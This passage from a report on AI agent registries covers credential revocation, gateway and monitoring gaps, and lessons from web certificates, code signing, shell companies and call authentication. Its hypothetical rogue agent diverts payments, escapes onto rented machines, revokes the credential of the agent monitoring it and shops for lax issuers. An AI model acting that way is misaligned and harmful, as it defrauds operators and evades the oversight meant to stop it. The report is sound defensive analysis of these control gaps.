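| Short lifetime with renewal | Whatever is left of the credential's life | One renewal per agent in each period | It can still check current credentials, but an outage that stops renewals soon locks every agent out |
| Push notice | Usually seconds or minutes | One message per service for each revocation | It misses the notice and keeps accepting the agent |

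Revocation lists put little load on a registry because every service can download the same file. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) puts the revocation delay at hours to days for traditional certificate lists and seconds to minutes for a newer, compact format.

Live queries are faster, but a service may have to answer a huge number of them. Let's Encrypt's *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (2025) reports a peak of about 340 billion status queries a month, or more than 140,000 a second. Let's Encrypt has since shut down its query service and now relies on published lists, partly to keep its systems simple.

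If credentials are short-lived, the registry can revoke one by refusing its next renewal, without having to notify anyone. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a lifetime of about five minutes. At that lifetime, the freight company's 100 instances would need 28,800 renewals a day, compared with 100 for 24-hour credentials. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that frequent reissuing doesn't work well for agents that run for a long time.

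The same paper points out that push notices need a central provider that stays in contact with everyone who might check a credential. Microsoft is such a provider for its own services. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, tokens for software that supports its notices can last up to 28 hours, while the default for other software is one hour. Microsoft says this doesn't weaken security, because important events trigger revocation. But Petri's *Understanding and Exploring Continuous Access Evaluation for Azure Active Directory* reports that notices can take up to 15 minutes to spread, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If a notice never arrived, a stolen token could work for more than a day.

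### When the registry is offline

A bank that can't reach the registry may have to either accept every agent or refuse every agent. If it accepts them all, somebody with a revoked credential could still use it by blocking the bank's connection to the registry. If it refuses them all, blocking the connection would shut out every agent, including all 100 of the freight company's instances.

Longer lifetimes make an outage less disruptive. If agents renew 24-hour credentials at evenly spread times, a two-hour outage would lock out about 8% of them. With five-minute credentials, it would lock out all of them within five minutes.

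The bank's choice could depend on the stakes. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) describes a system that refuses high-consequence actions when it can't get fresh revocation data. Under such a rule, the bank could block a £20,000 transfer during an outage but still let an agent look up a balance. The system also requires services that keep a copy of the data to limit its age and record which version they used for each decision.

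Deochake's design removes the need to contact a registry for routine checks. A controlling agent issues a signed "heartbeat" every 10 seconds, and each of its sub-agents must present a recent one with every proof of identity. The bank can check the heartbeat using only a stored public key and a clock. If the operator shuts down the controlling agent, the heartbeats stop and its sub-agents lose access within about 40 seconds. In a test with 49 agents based on GPT-4o-mini, the whole group lost access within the predicted time.

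Somebody who stole the heartbeat key could keep producing heartbeats until the bank received a notice to reject that key. A broken connection between the controlling agent and its sub-agents would look the same as a revocation, so honest agents would also lose access. The design doesn't detect misbehaviour, so somebody has to decide when to stop the heartbeats.

### How long does a rogue agent have?

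The time during which a rogue agent can use a credential has three parts:

exposure window = time to detect + time to decide + time for the news to spread or the credential to expire

Suppose the freight company takes 21 days to notice that instance 17 is diverting payments, and then revokes its credential immediately. If the bank relies on expiry and the credential has a full 24 hours left, the window is 22 days. Cutting the credential's life to five minutes shortens the window by less than 5%, to 21 days and five minutes. If a monitoring tool had caught the problem in one minute, the same change would have cut the window from just over 24 hours to six minutes. Short lifetimes therefore help operators most when they already detect problems quickly.

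During those 21 days, the registry would approve renewals as usual, so whoever controls the company's machine could renew a five-minute credential more than 6,000 times. A thief who copied only the current credential and could not renew it would lose access within five minutes, even if nobody noticed the theft.

The Cloud Security Alliance describes tokens that last five minutes by default and have a limit on renewals. With a limit of 12, a token would last at most 65 minutes. But if the machine can automatically request a new token after that, an attacker who controls the machine can too. The limit helps most if someone elsewhere has to approve the new token.

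#### METR's stolen key

METR (2026) describes a theft that went unnoticed for about as long as the one in the example. In March 2026, an app on a researcher's own cloud machine had a flaw that silently switched off its login check. An outsider took an API key from the machine and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the AI company had given METR for free.

METR attributes the theft to an external attacker, not to AI agents running in its evaluations. It suspects the attacker was looking for exposed keys to AI services, but it hasn't named anyone. In May, METR learned that hackers who seemed to want money were targeting it, and saw them use agents heavily to look for weaknesses, but it hasn't linked them to the March theft. The case is evidence of how long a stolen key can go unnoticed, but it doesn't show that a rogue AI stole one.

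METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Its staff were used to experiments that consumed huge amounts of text and produced strange errors, many of them spurious. Its usage dashboard didn't show every user the requests that had hit a rate limit. And because the credits were free, no bill arrived and no budget ran out. At the time, METR also had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

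The thief used about $29,000 in credits a day on average, so an alert set at $30,000 would have gone off on the second day. That would have shortened the window far more than a five-minute token, although METR's own experiments might have set off so many alerts that staff ignored them. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, started monitoring for unusual key use and shortened the lifetimes of its credentials.

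#### Counting uses instead of minutes

An agent can do a lot of damage in a time that would seem short to a person. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates that an agent making 100 requests a second could make 6,000 if its revoked credential kept working for 60 seconds before expiring. If a push notice of the revocation took five seconds to arrive, the agent could still make 500.

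Parakhin proposes credentials that expire after a fixed number of uses. A credential good for 50 uses allows at most 50 requests after revocation, however fast the agent sends them. SAGA's request limits work similarly. South and colleagues also recommend counting uses, because they consider revocation for delegated agents largely unsolved.

Parakhin's simulations confirmed the limit, but each credential has its own allowance of 50 uses, so an agent with ten credentials could make 500 requests. An agent making 100 requests a second would need two new credentials every second. A bank couldn't rely on the count alone, since a thief may need only one payment.

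### Why delivering a notice isn't enough

A company may run several gateways, which are programs that decide which of its agents' requests reach tools such as databases. Gateways often store permissions locally to save time. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows that some gateways can keep using an old permission after the revocation notice has arrived.

They divide a revocation into six stages:

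- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** The sending system places a signed notice in its queue.
- **C2:** The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
- **C3:** The receiving system verifies and stores it.
- **C4:** Every gateway blocks the agent and returns a receipt.
- **C5:** Independent checks find that none of the agent's forbidden actions took effect during a set period.

Under their "outcome contract", a revocation is complete only if C0, C4 and C5 all hold for a list of gateways and a period fixed in advance. Evidence up to C3 can't show that a revocation is complete, because two systems could have identical records to that point even if every gateway in the first has blocked the agent and one gateway in the second never got the message.

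Liu and colleagues tested this on 16 cloud machines, with eight gateways split evenly between two receivers. When everything worked, the gateways blocked all 225 test requests. The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, but its gateways let through all 112 requests sent to them, and every one changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and when the experiment was repeated on new machines. Restoring the link stopped the requests.

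The proportion of about half reflects how the researchers divided the requests between gateways. It doesn't indicate how often such faults happen in practice.

In another test, an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini chose its own actions while working on ten tasks. When revocation worked, the gateways blocked all 31 further requests the agent made across 20 runs. With the fault, the agent made 344 further requests, and 145 changes took effect. The agent completed very few of its tasks, so the test is better evidence of whether requests get through after revocation than of how a capable rogue agent would behave.

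A registry could therefore ask the bank for proof that it has blocked instance 17, instead of assuming so once the bank acknowledges a notice. It could also give the bank a second way to learn that the credential has been withdrawn. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways, a fifth of which couldn't receive the operator's notices. When they combined push notices with an independent way to recover missed ones, each gateway let through an average of 0.9 unauthorised requests, compared with 50.5 when gateways checked a log every ten seconds. With half the gateways cut off, the combined method still worked better but sent more messages than the researchers' limit allowed.

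#### Work already under way

Even a gateway that blocks every new request may have already passed on an earlier one. Suppose that on Wednesday instance 17 schedules a payment for Friday, and on Thursday the registry revokes its credential. If the bank checked the credential only when it accepted the order, the payment will still go out.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe how queued jobs, reservations and derived credentials can outlast the process that created them. In their small set of tests, neither cancelling a task nor withdrawing its authorisation centrally stopped an action that the agent had already scheduled. The action failed only when the service carrying it out checked for the revocation just before doing so.

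Stopping everything connected with instance 17 could also stop work that is still authorised. A booking agent might be working for both the freight company and another customer. Zhu and Wang would stop its work for the freight company but let it continue for the other customer if that customer's authorisation is sufficient by itself. If a service can't show what happened to the outstanding work, their system reports the result as undetermined, not as stopped.

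A company can also remain legally bound by an agent's actions after revoking its authority. Blycha and colleagues note that, at common law, this can happen if the company has presented the agent as authorised and the other party acts in good faith, unaware of the revocation. The freight company might therefore have to honour an order that instance 17 placed after losing its credential.

### What revocation leaves untouched

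Revoking an agent's credential doesn't stop the agent from running. If instance 17 is still on the freight company's server, the company can stop it there, but an escaped copy on rented machines would keep running for as long as it could pay the rent. It could still spend cryptocurrency, use services that don't check credentials, and continue work it had already arranged with other agents.

A rogue agent may hold credentials from more than one issuer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected credentials for several systems, so withdrawing one wouldn't have ended their access. METR's attacker had added a separate way to get back into a researcher's machine, and replacing only the stolen key would have left it open. METR stopped the machine, replaced every credential on it, cut off the researcher's access and wiped their laptop.

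An operator therefore needs a record of which machines, accounts and credentials each agent can use. The registry can supply only part of that record, because an agent may have obtained some of them without telling anyone.

### Cutting off the wrong agent

Faster revocation leaves less time to check whether an alarm is correct. Suppose a registry covers a million agents, 100 of which are rogue. Its alarm detects 99% of the rogue agents but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. If the registry revoked credentials automatically, it would stop 99 rogue agents and about 1,000 harmless ones. Having a person review each alarm would spare most of the harmless agents but give the rogue ones longer to act.

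A temporary suspension is a reasonable compromise. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats "suspended" as a separate state from "retired", which lets an operator restore an agent after an investigation. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) favours short, reversible suspensions because an automatic alarm in its small lab study mistakenly cut off a legitimate agent.

An attacker could also cause false revocations. Someone who broke into the freight company's registry account could revoke all 100 instances and halt its business without forging any credentials. A rogue instance might revoke the credential of an agent that monitors it. The registry could let an operator suspend one agent immediately but require a second person to approve a mass revocation. That would slow the response if all 100 instances had been hijacked, so the registry might let the operator suspend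 them all for a few minutes while it contacts the second person.

Restoring an agent can take as long as cutting it off. If a registry revokes instance 37's credential by mistake and then corrects the error, a bank that uses a daily list might keep refusing the instance until the next day.

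## What have older identity systems achieved against abuse?

No agent registry has yet been used widely enough to show how many rogue agents it would keep out. The best evidence comes from older systems that give IDs to websites, software publishers, telephone callers and companies. Criminals have spent years trying to get around these systems, and researchers have measured some of the criminals' successes.

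| System | What a valid ID is meant to show | Who issues it | Who can refuse those without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificates | The holder controls a web address | Certificate authorities | Browsers |
| Software signing | A named publisher signed this exact program | Certificate authorities | Operating systems and security software |
| Caller authentication | A telephone company vouches for the number on display | The caller's telephone company | The telephone companies that carry the call |
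| Company registration | The company exists and has identifiable owners | Government registers, often through private agents | Banks and trading partners |

### False certificates for Google

A browser warns its user when a website has no valid certificate. In 2011, any certificate authority that browsers trusted could issue a certificate for any website, so Google's users depended on every authority being careful.

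DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, was not careful enough. According to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*, an intruder got into its public web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached its secure network two weeks later. The attack produced 531 false certificates, including one for Google's sites, and iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security* reports that it may have compromised up to 300,000 Iranian users. *Operation Black Tulip*, a note from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, says somebody used the certificates to eavesdrop on email and web browsing in Iran for almost two months. DigiNotar did not immediately tell its customers or the government.

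The attack became public after Google's Chrome browser warned a user in Iran. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites should use, so it could reject a certificate that was otherwise valid. Browser makers then stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt. Its honest customers, including parts of the Dutch government, had to find replacements quickly.

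Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An authority submits each new certificate to a log and gets back a signed receipt. Chrome has required these receipts for new certificates since 2018. Anyone can search the logs, so website owners can look for certificates they never ordered. The logs use chained hashes, which make it hard to alter or delete an old entry unnoticed.

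Logs make it much harder to use a false certificate secretly for two months, although they don't stop a careless authority from issuing one. They would suit an agent registry well, because the freight company could watch for credentials that somebody else had obtained in its name. Logging every credential would be a bad idea, though. With five-minute credentials, the company would generate thousands of entries a day, which would reveal a lot about its business. A registry could instead log only the longer-lasting credentials that let an operator enrol agents.

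#### How HTTPS became normal

Certificates also make possible HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol. For years, many websites did without it, until browsers began to penalise them. In 2018, for example, Chrome started marking all unencrypted pages "Not secure". Let's Encrypt was by then giving certificates away, so website owners could avoid the label for free. Most of the web switched without any general law requiring it.

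By 2020, most phishing sites, which imitate a bank or shop to collect passwords, also used HTTPS. Their certificates were usually genuine, because an ordinary certificate shows only that the site's operator controls its web address, and a scammer who rents an address that looks like a bank's does control it.

The system succeeded partly because its check was easy to pass. If every website had needed a certificate that named a verified company, fewer scammers would have qualified, but so would fewer hobbyists and small businesses, and browser makers could hardly have pressured them all into applying. Agent registries face the same trade-off between keeping out bad actors and getting widely adopted.

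### Malware with a valid signature

Software publishers sign their programs so that an operating system can check who made a program and whether anyone has changed it since. Windows may warn about an unsigned program or refuse to run it, so a valid signature can be very useful to malware writers. Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, carried signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese electronics companies.

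Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (2017), in *Certified Malware*, looked for this kind of abuse in ordinary malware. They note that antivirus programs often skip signed files. They reviewed more than 150,000 malware samples from a 2014 data set and found 325 with signatures, according to Threatpost's *Assessing Weaknesses in Public Key Infrastructure*. Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software* reports that 189 of the 325 had valid signatures and 136 had malformed ones.

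Only about 0.2% of the samples were signed, so most malware in that data set had no signature. *The Broken Shield* (2018), a follow-up by the same group and two other co-authors, notes that issuers had not revoked two-thirds of the compromised certificates in the earlier study.

Revocation sometimes failed even when the issuer acted. Kim, Kwon and colleagues found that some issuers had set the wrong revocation date. The date matters because programs signed before it usually stay valid, so that people can keep using a publisher's older software. If a thief steals a key on 1 March and signs malware on 10 March, but the issuer revokes the certificate as of 1 April, Windows may go on accepting the malware. They also found that some revocations never reached users' computers.

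An agent registry would have to choose revocation dates in the same way. If the freight company discovers on Friday that instance 17 went rogue on Monday, revoking its credential as of Friday leaves four days of bad orders looking valid, but revoking it as of Monday could cancel good orders along with the bad ones.

Some criminals buy code-signing certificates on an underground market, so they don't need to steal a key. In *Issued for Abuse*, Kozák, Gates and colleagues (2018) investigated four leading vendors in this trade. OWASP's slides on the trade, *Black Market of Code signings certs*, conclude that the certificates appear to come directly from certificate authorities and that the supply seems reliable. The proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that vendors apply in the name of shell companies or companies they impersonate. If so, the authorities' check on applicants fails because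 the check on companies has already failed.

### Companies with no visible owner

A shell company has no real business but can hold a bank account and sign contracts. International rules require whoever sets one up for a customer to find out who the customer is. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers to test whether this rule is followed.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment. In 2010 and 2011, the team emailed 7,146 enquiries to almost 3,800 firms that set up companies, in more than 170 countries and territories. The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted to limit their liability, reduce their taxes and keep their affairs confidential. Each asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The team randomly varied the customer's nationality and other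 details to see whether firms were stricter with riskier customers.

The firms answered 2,781 of the enquiries:

- in 1,418 cases (51% of replies), they asked for photo identification, and in about half of these they wanted a certified copy;
- in 747 cases (27%), they refused the business;
- in 616 cases (22%), they asked for no identification at all.

Findley and his colleagues also calculated that, to get an offer without showing identification, a customer would have to approach an average of more than 25 firms in offshore financial centres but only about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD, many of which had helped write the rules. In the United States, most firms didn't reply, but more than 40% of those that did were willing to skip the check.

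Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that a customer's risk made little difference to whether firms complied. Firms complied less often when the customer offered to pay a premium, and mentioning international law had no significant effect.

A second round, in 2020 and 2021, showed no sign of improvement. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of all enquiries, while requests for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. Findley and colleagues call the comparison tentative because the second list of firms was different and some firms from the first round had closed. The figures also count offers made by email, not companies formed, and some firms may have asked for documents later.

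Stricter laws seem to have helped a little. Countries with tougher rules on paper in 2010 tended to have more compliant firms, but the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation between countries. Public registers of owners were the big reform of the following decade, but many of them didn't verify entries. Britain's register, for example, listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain has since started to require identity checks.

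These results measure how often suppliers fail to check identification, a rate that is still a guess for agents. If each firm independently has an 8.7% chance of making an offer without identification, a customer who writes to 20 firms has about an 84% chance of getting at least one such offer.

### Signed telephone calls

STIR/SHAKEN, the American system for authenticating calls, comes closest to the proposed agent registries. It targets spoofing, in which a caller displays a false number. *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), explains how it works. The caller's telephone company signs a message that contains the number and one of three grades:

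- **A:** The company knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number.
- **B:** It knows the customer but has not verified the link.
- **C:** It can't vouch for the caller, for instance because the call came from abroad.

The company at the other end checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it suspicious.

Telephone companies also follow a rule similar to AULA's admission rule. Each must file a plan for preventing illegal calls with a federal database, and may accept calls only from companies that have filed one. To sign calls, a company also needs a token from an administrator that works under the system's governing body, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA).

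#### What the grades are worth

Call signing has spread slowly. Large carriers had to start signing in 2021, and five years later 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). That was the highest share the company had seen. TransNexus sells call-authentication software and counts only the calls its customers receive.

The gaps are mostly at smaller companies. TNS (2026), another vendor, reports that the largest carriers signed 85% of the calls between them in 2025, while smaller ones signed 17.5%. One reason is that the system works only on internet-based networks, so a signature can get lost when a call passes through older equipment. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* counts eight organisations that raised this problem with the FCC.

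Calls with higher grades were less likely to be robocalls (automated calls, not all of them illegal). In TransNexus' August data, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with an A, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. But companies that profit from robocalls have little reason to grade them honestly, and the ten companies with the highest proportion of robocalls among the calls they signed gave an A to 71% of their calls.

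The FCC collected similar evidence from the American Bankers Association, which looked at 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or a B. In the best-known case, Lingo Telecom gave an A to 3,978 calls that displayed a false number and played an AI imitation of President Biden's voice.

#### Removing the companies that help

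Call tracing has probably improved. STI-GA (2026) says that signatures make calls faster to trace because each one identifies the company that put the call on the network. However, it gives no figures and is judging its own system. The trail also leads first to a telephone company, which then has to identify its customer.

Acting on that information has been harder. The FCC cites an analysis that attributes 80% of illegal calls to 25 carriers. In one case, investigators repeatedly traced scam calls to a company called SK Teleco and told the carriers that had passed those calls on, but the carriers kept accepting calls from the company. The FCC believes that some companies avoid even basic checks on one another because they want the revenue.

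Removing a company from one list may not remove it from another. In December 2024, the FCC ordered the removal of more than 2,000 filings from its database. STI-GA found 52 possible matches among the companies that could sign calls, and seven had lost their tokens by the end of 2025. Some of the 52 had another filing under a related name, and others quickly filed again. STI-GA says it moved cautiously to avoid revoking a token by mistake.

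It enforced its fee rules more strictly. In 2025, the administrator revoked the tokens of 99 companies that hadn't paid their fees and 99 that hadn't supplied the revenue data used to set them. According to the FCC, STI-GA had never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative for any other reason, though it had acted on FCC orders and had persuaded some companies to correct their grading. The FCC now proposes to make STI-GA investigate complaints more actively.

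The number of robocalls has barely changed. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) counted 44.5 billion in the first ten months of 2025, slightly more than in the same months of 2024, although the monthly figure had been falling since April. Nobody knows how many there would have been without STIR/SHAKEN.

Some of the abuse appears to have moved from the largest carriers to others. TNS (2023) reported that the seven largest carriers originated 8% of unwanted robocalls in the first half of 2022 and 2% a year later. In December 2025, the FCC (2025) said that bad actors had used the growing number of internet telephone companies to get around its protections. Phillips (2026) reported that the FCC was still closing such routes on 19 November 2026, when it voted to bar several Chinese firms from direct access to American numbers.

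### Does the weakest issuer set the standard?

An identity system is only as strict as its laxest issuer when abusers can choose the issuer and everyone accepts the credentials it grants. The DigiNotar attacker didn't need to break into Google's usual certificate authority, and a customer who wants an anonymous company can avoid the firms that ask for a passport. In both systems, making the careful issuers stricter would have achieved very little.

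Those who rely on IDs can raise the standard by refusing a weak issuer's. A few browser makers could shut out the certificate issuer DigiNotar because almost everyone reaches the web through their products. They also earned nothing from DigiNotar's certificates. American telephone companies, by contrast, earn money from the calls they carry, and a company that one carrier refuses can look for another. Agent registries would probably work better under the browser arrangement, with a few large counterparties that decide which issuers to accept and have no financial stake in any of them, though this would concentrate power.

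A valid ID is weak evidence of good conduct in all four systems. Phishing sites have genuine certificates, and some malware has had valid signatures. The telephone grades are the best attempt to make an ID a better guide to conduct, and an A grade is associated with fewer robocalls on average. But the grade is least informative for the companies that cause the most trouble, because they award their own grades. An agent registry would probably have the same problem if operators could rate the safety of their own agents.

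There is less evidence that IDs help more with tracing than with exclusion. That claim fits the telephone system, where signatures identify the first company in the chain but illegal calls continue. It doesn't fit cases involving stolen signing keys or anonymous companies, where the name on the record belongs to a victim or to nobody. The web is a partial counterexample, since browsers excluded an entire issuer within days of learning about the attack. Tracing seems to help most when the issuer has checked its customers and somebody is able and willing to act on the result.

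Partial coverage also lets scammers hide among the unsigned calls. Since 45% of calls still arrive unsigned, a telephone company that refused them all would cut off many ordinary people. Most websites have a similar problem with agents, because refusing every visitor without an agent ID would also shut out humans.

### Where AI agents differ

More than 550 American telephone companies joined the signing system in 2025, an unusually high number. The administrator checked each one against federal databases, and had to stop authorising newcomers when a government shutdown made those databases unavailable. The freight company could start 550 agents in a morning, so a registry could run checks like these on operators but not on every agent.

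A well-designed agent credential would protect against copying better than the signatures that Stuxnet carried. A program's signature is copied along with the file, so every copy of signed malware looks as valid as the first. A copied agent, however, fails the bank's challenge unless it can also use the key.

Agents also act much faster than the people who run these systems. The FCC asked whether 10 business days would be long enough for STI-GA to review evidence of wrongdoing and act on it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took over several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. The FCC also asked whether STI-GA should suspend a token immediately in egregious cases and investigate afterwards, which would be similar to the temporary suspensions proposed for agents.

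Speed also makes it easier to find a careless issuer. A person might need a few hours to write to ten firms and read their replies, which is already little effort for an anonymous company. An agent could write to all 3,800 in minutes. At the rate in the first round of the experiment, it would get about 330 offers that required no identification. An issuer that checks 99% of applicants properly might be good enough against people who apply once, but not against an agent that applies 1,000 times under different names. Issuers would need to share information about suspicious applications, which the firms in the experiment had no routine way of doing.

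Older identity systems also rely on someone having something to lose. Of the 99 telephone companies that lost their tokens over unpaid fees, 40 paid and got them back. A registered operator would probably respond similarly, because it wants its agents to keep working. This gives a registry some influence over instance 17 through the freight company.

An escaped copy has no licence, business or reputation to protect. Arbel and colleagues argue that a fine could still influence it, but somebody would first have to reach its funds. The penalties would have to fall on the people and companies that supply it. That can be difficult even when the suppliers are known. In the telephone system, SK Teleco's partners kept carrying its calls after investigators told them where the scams came from.
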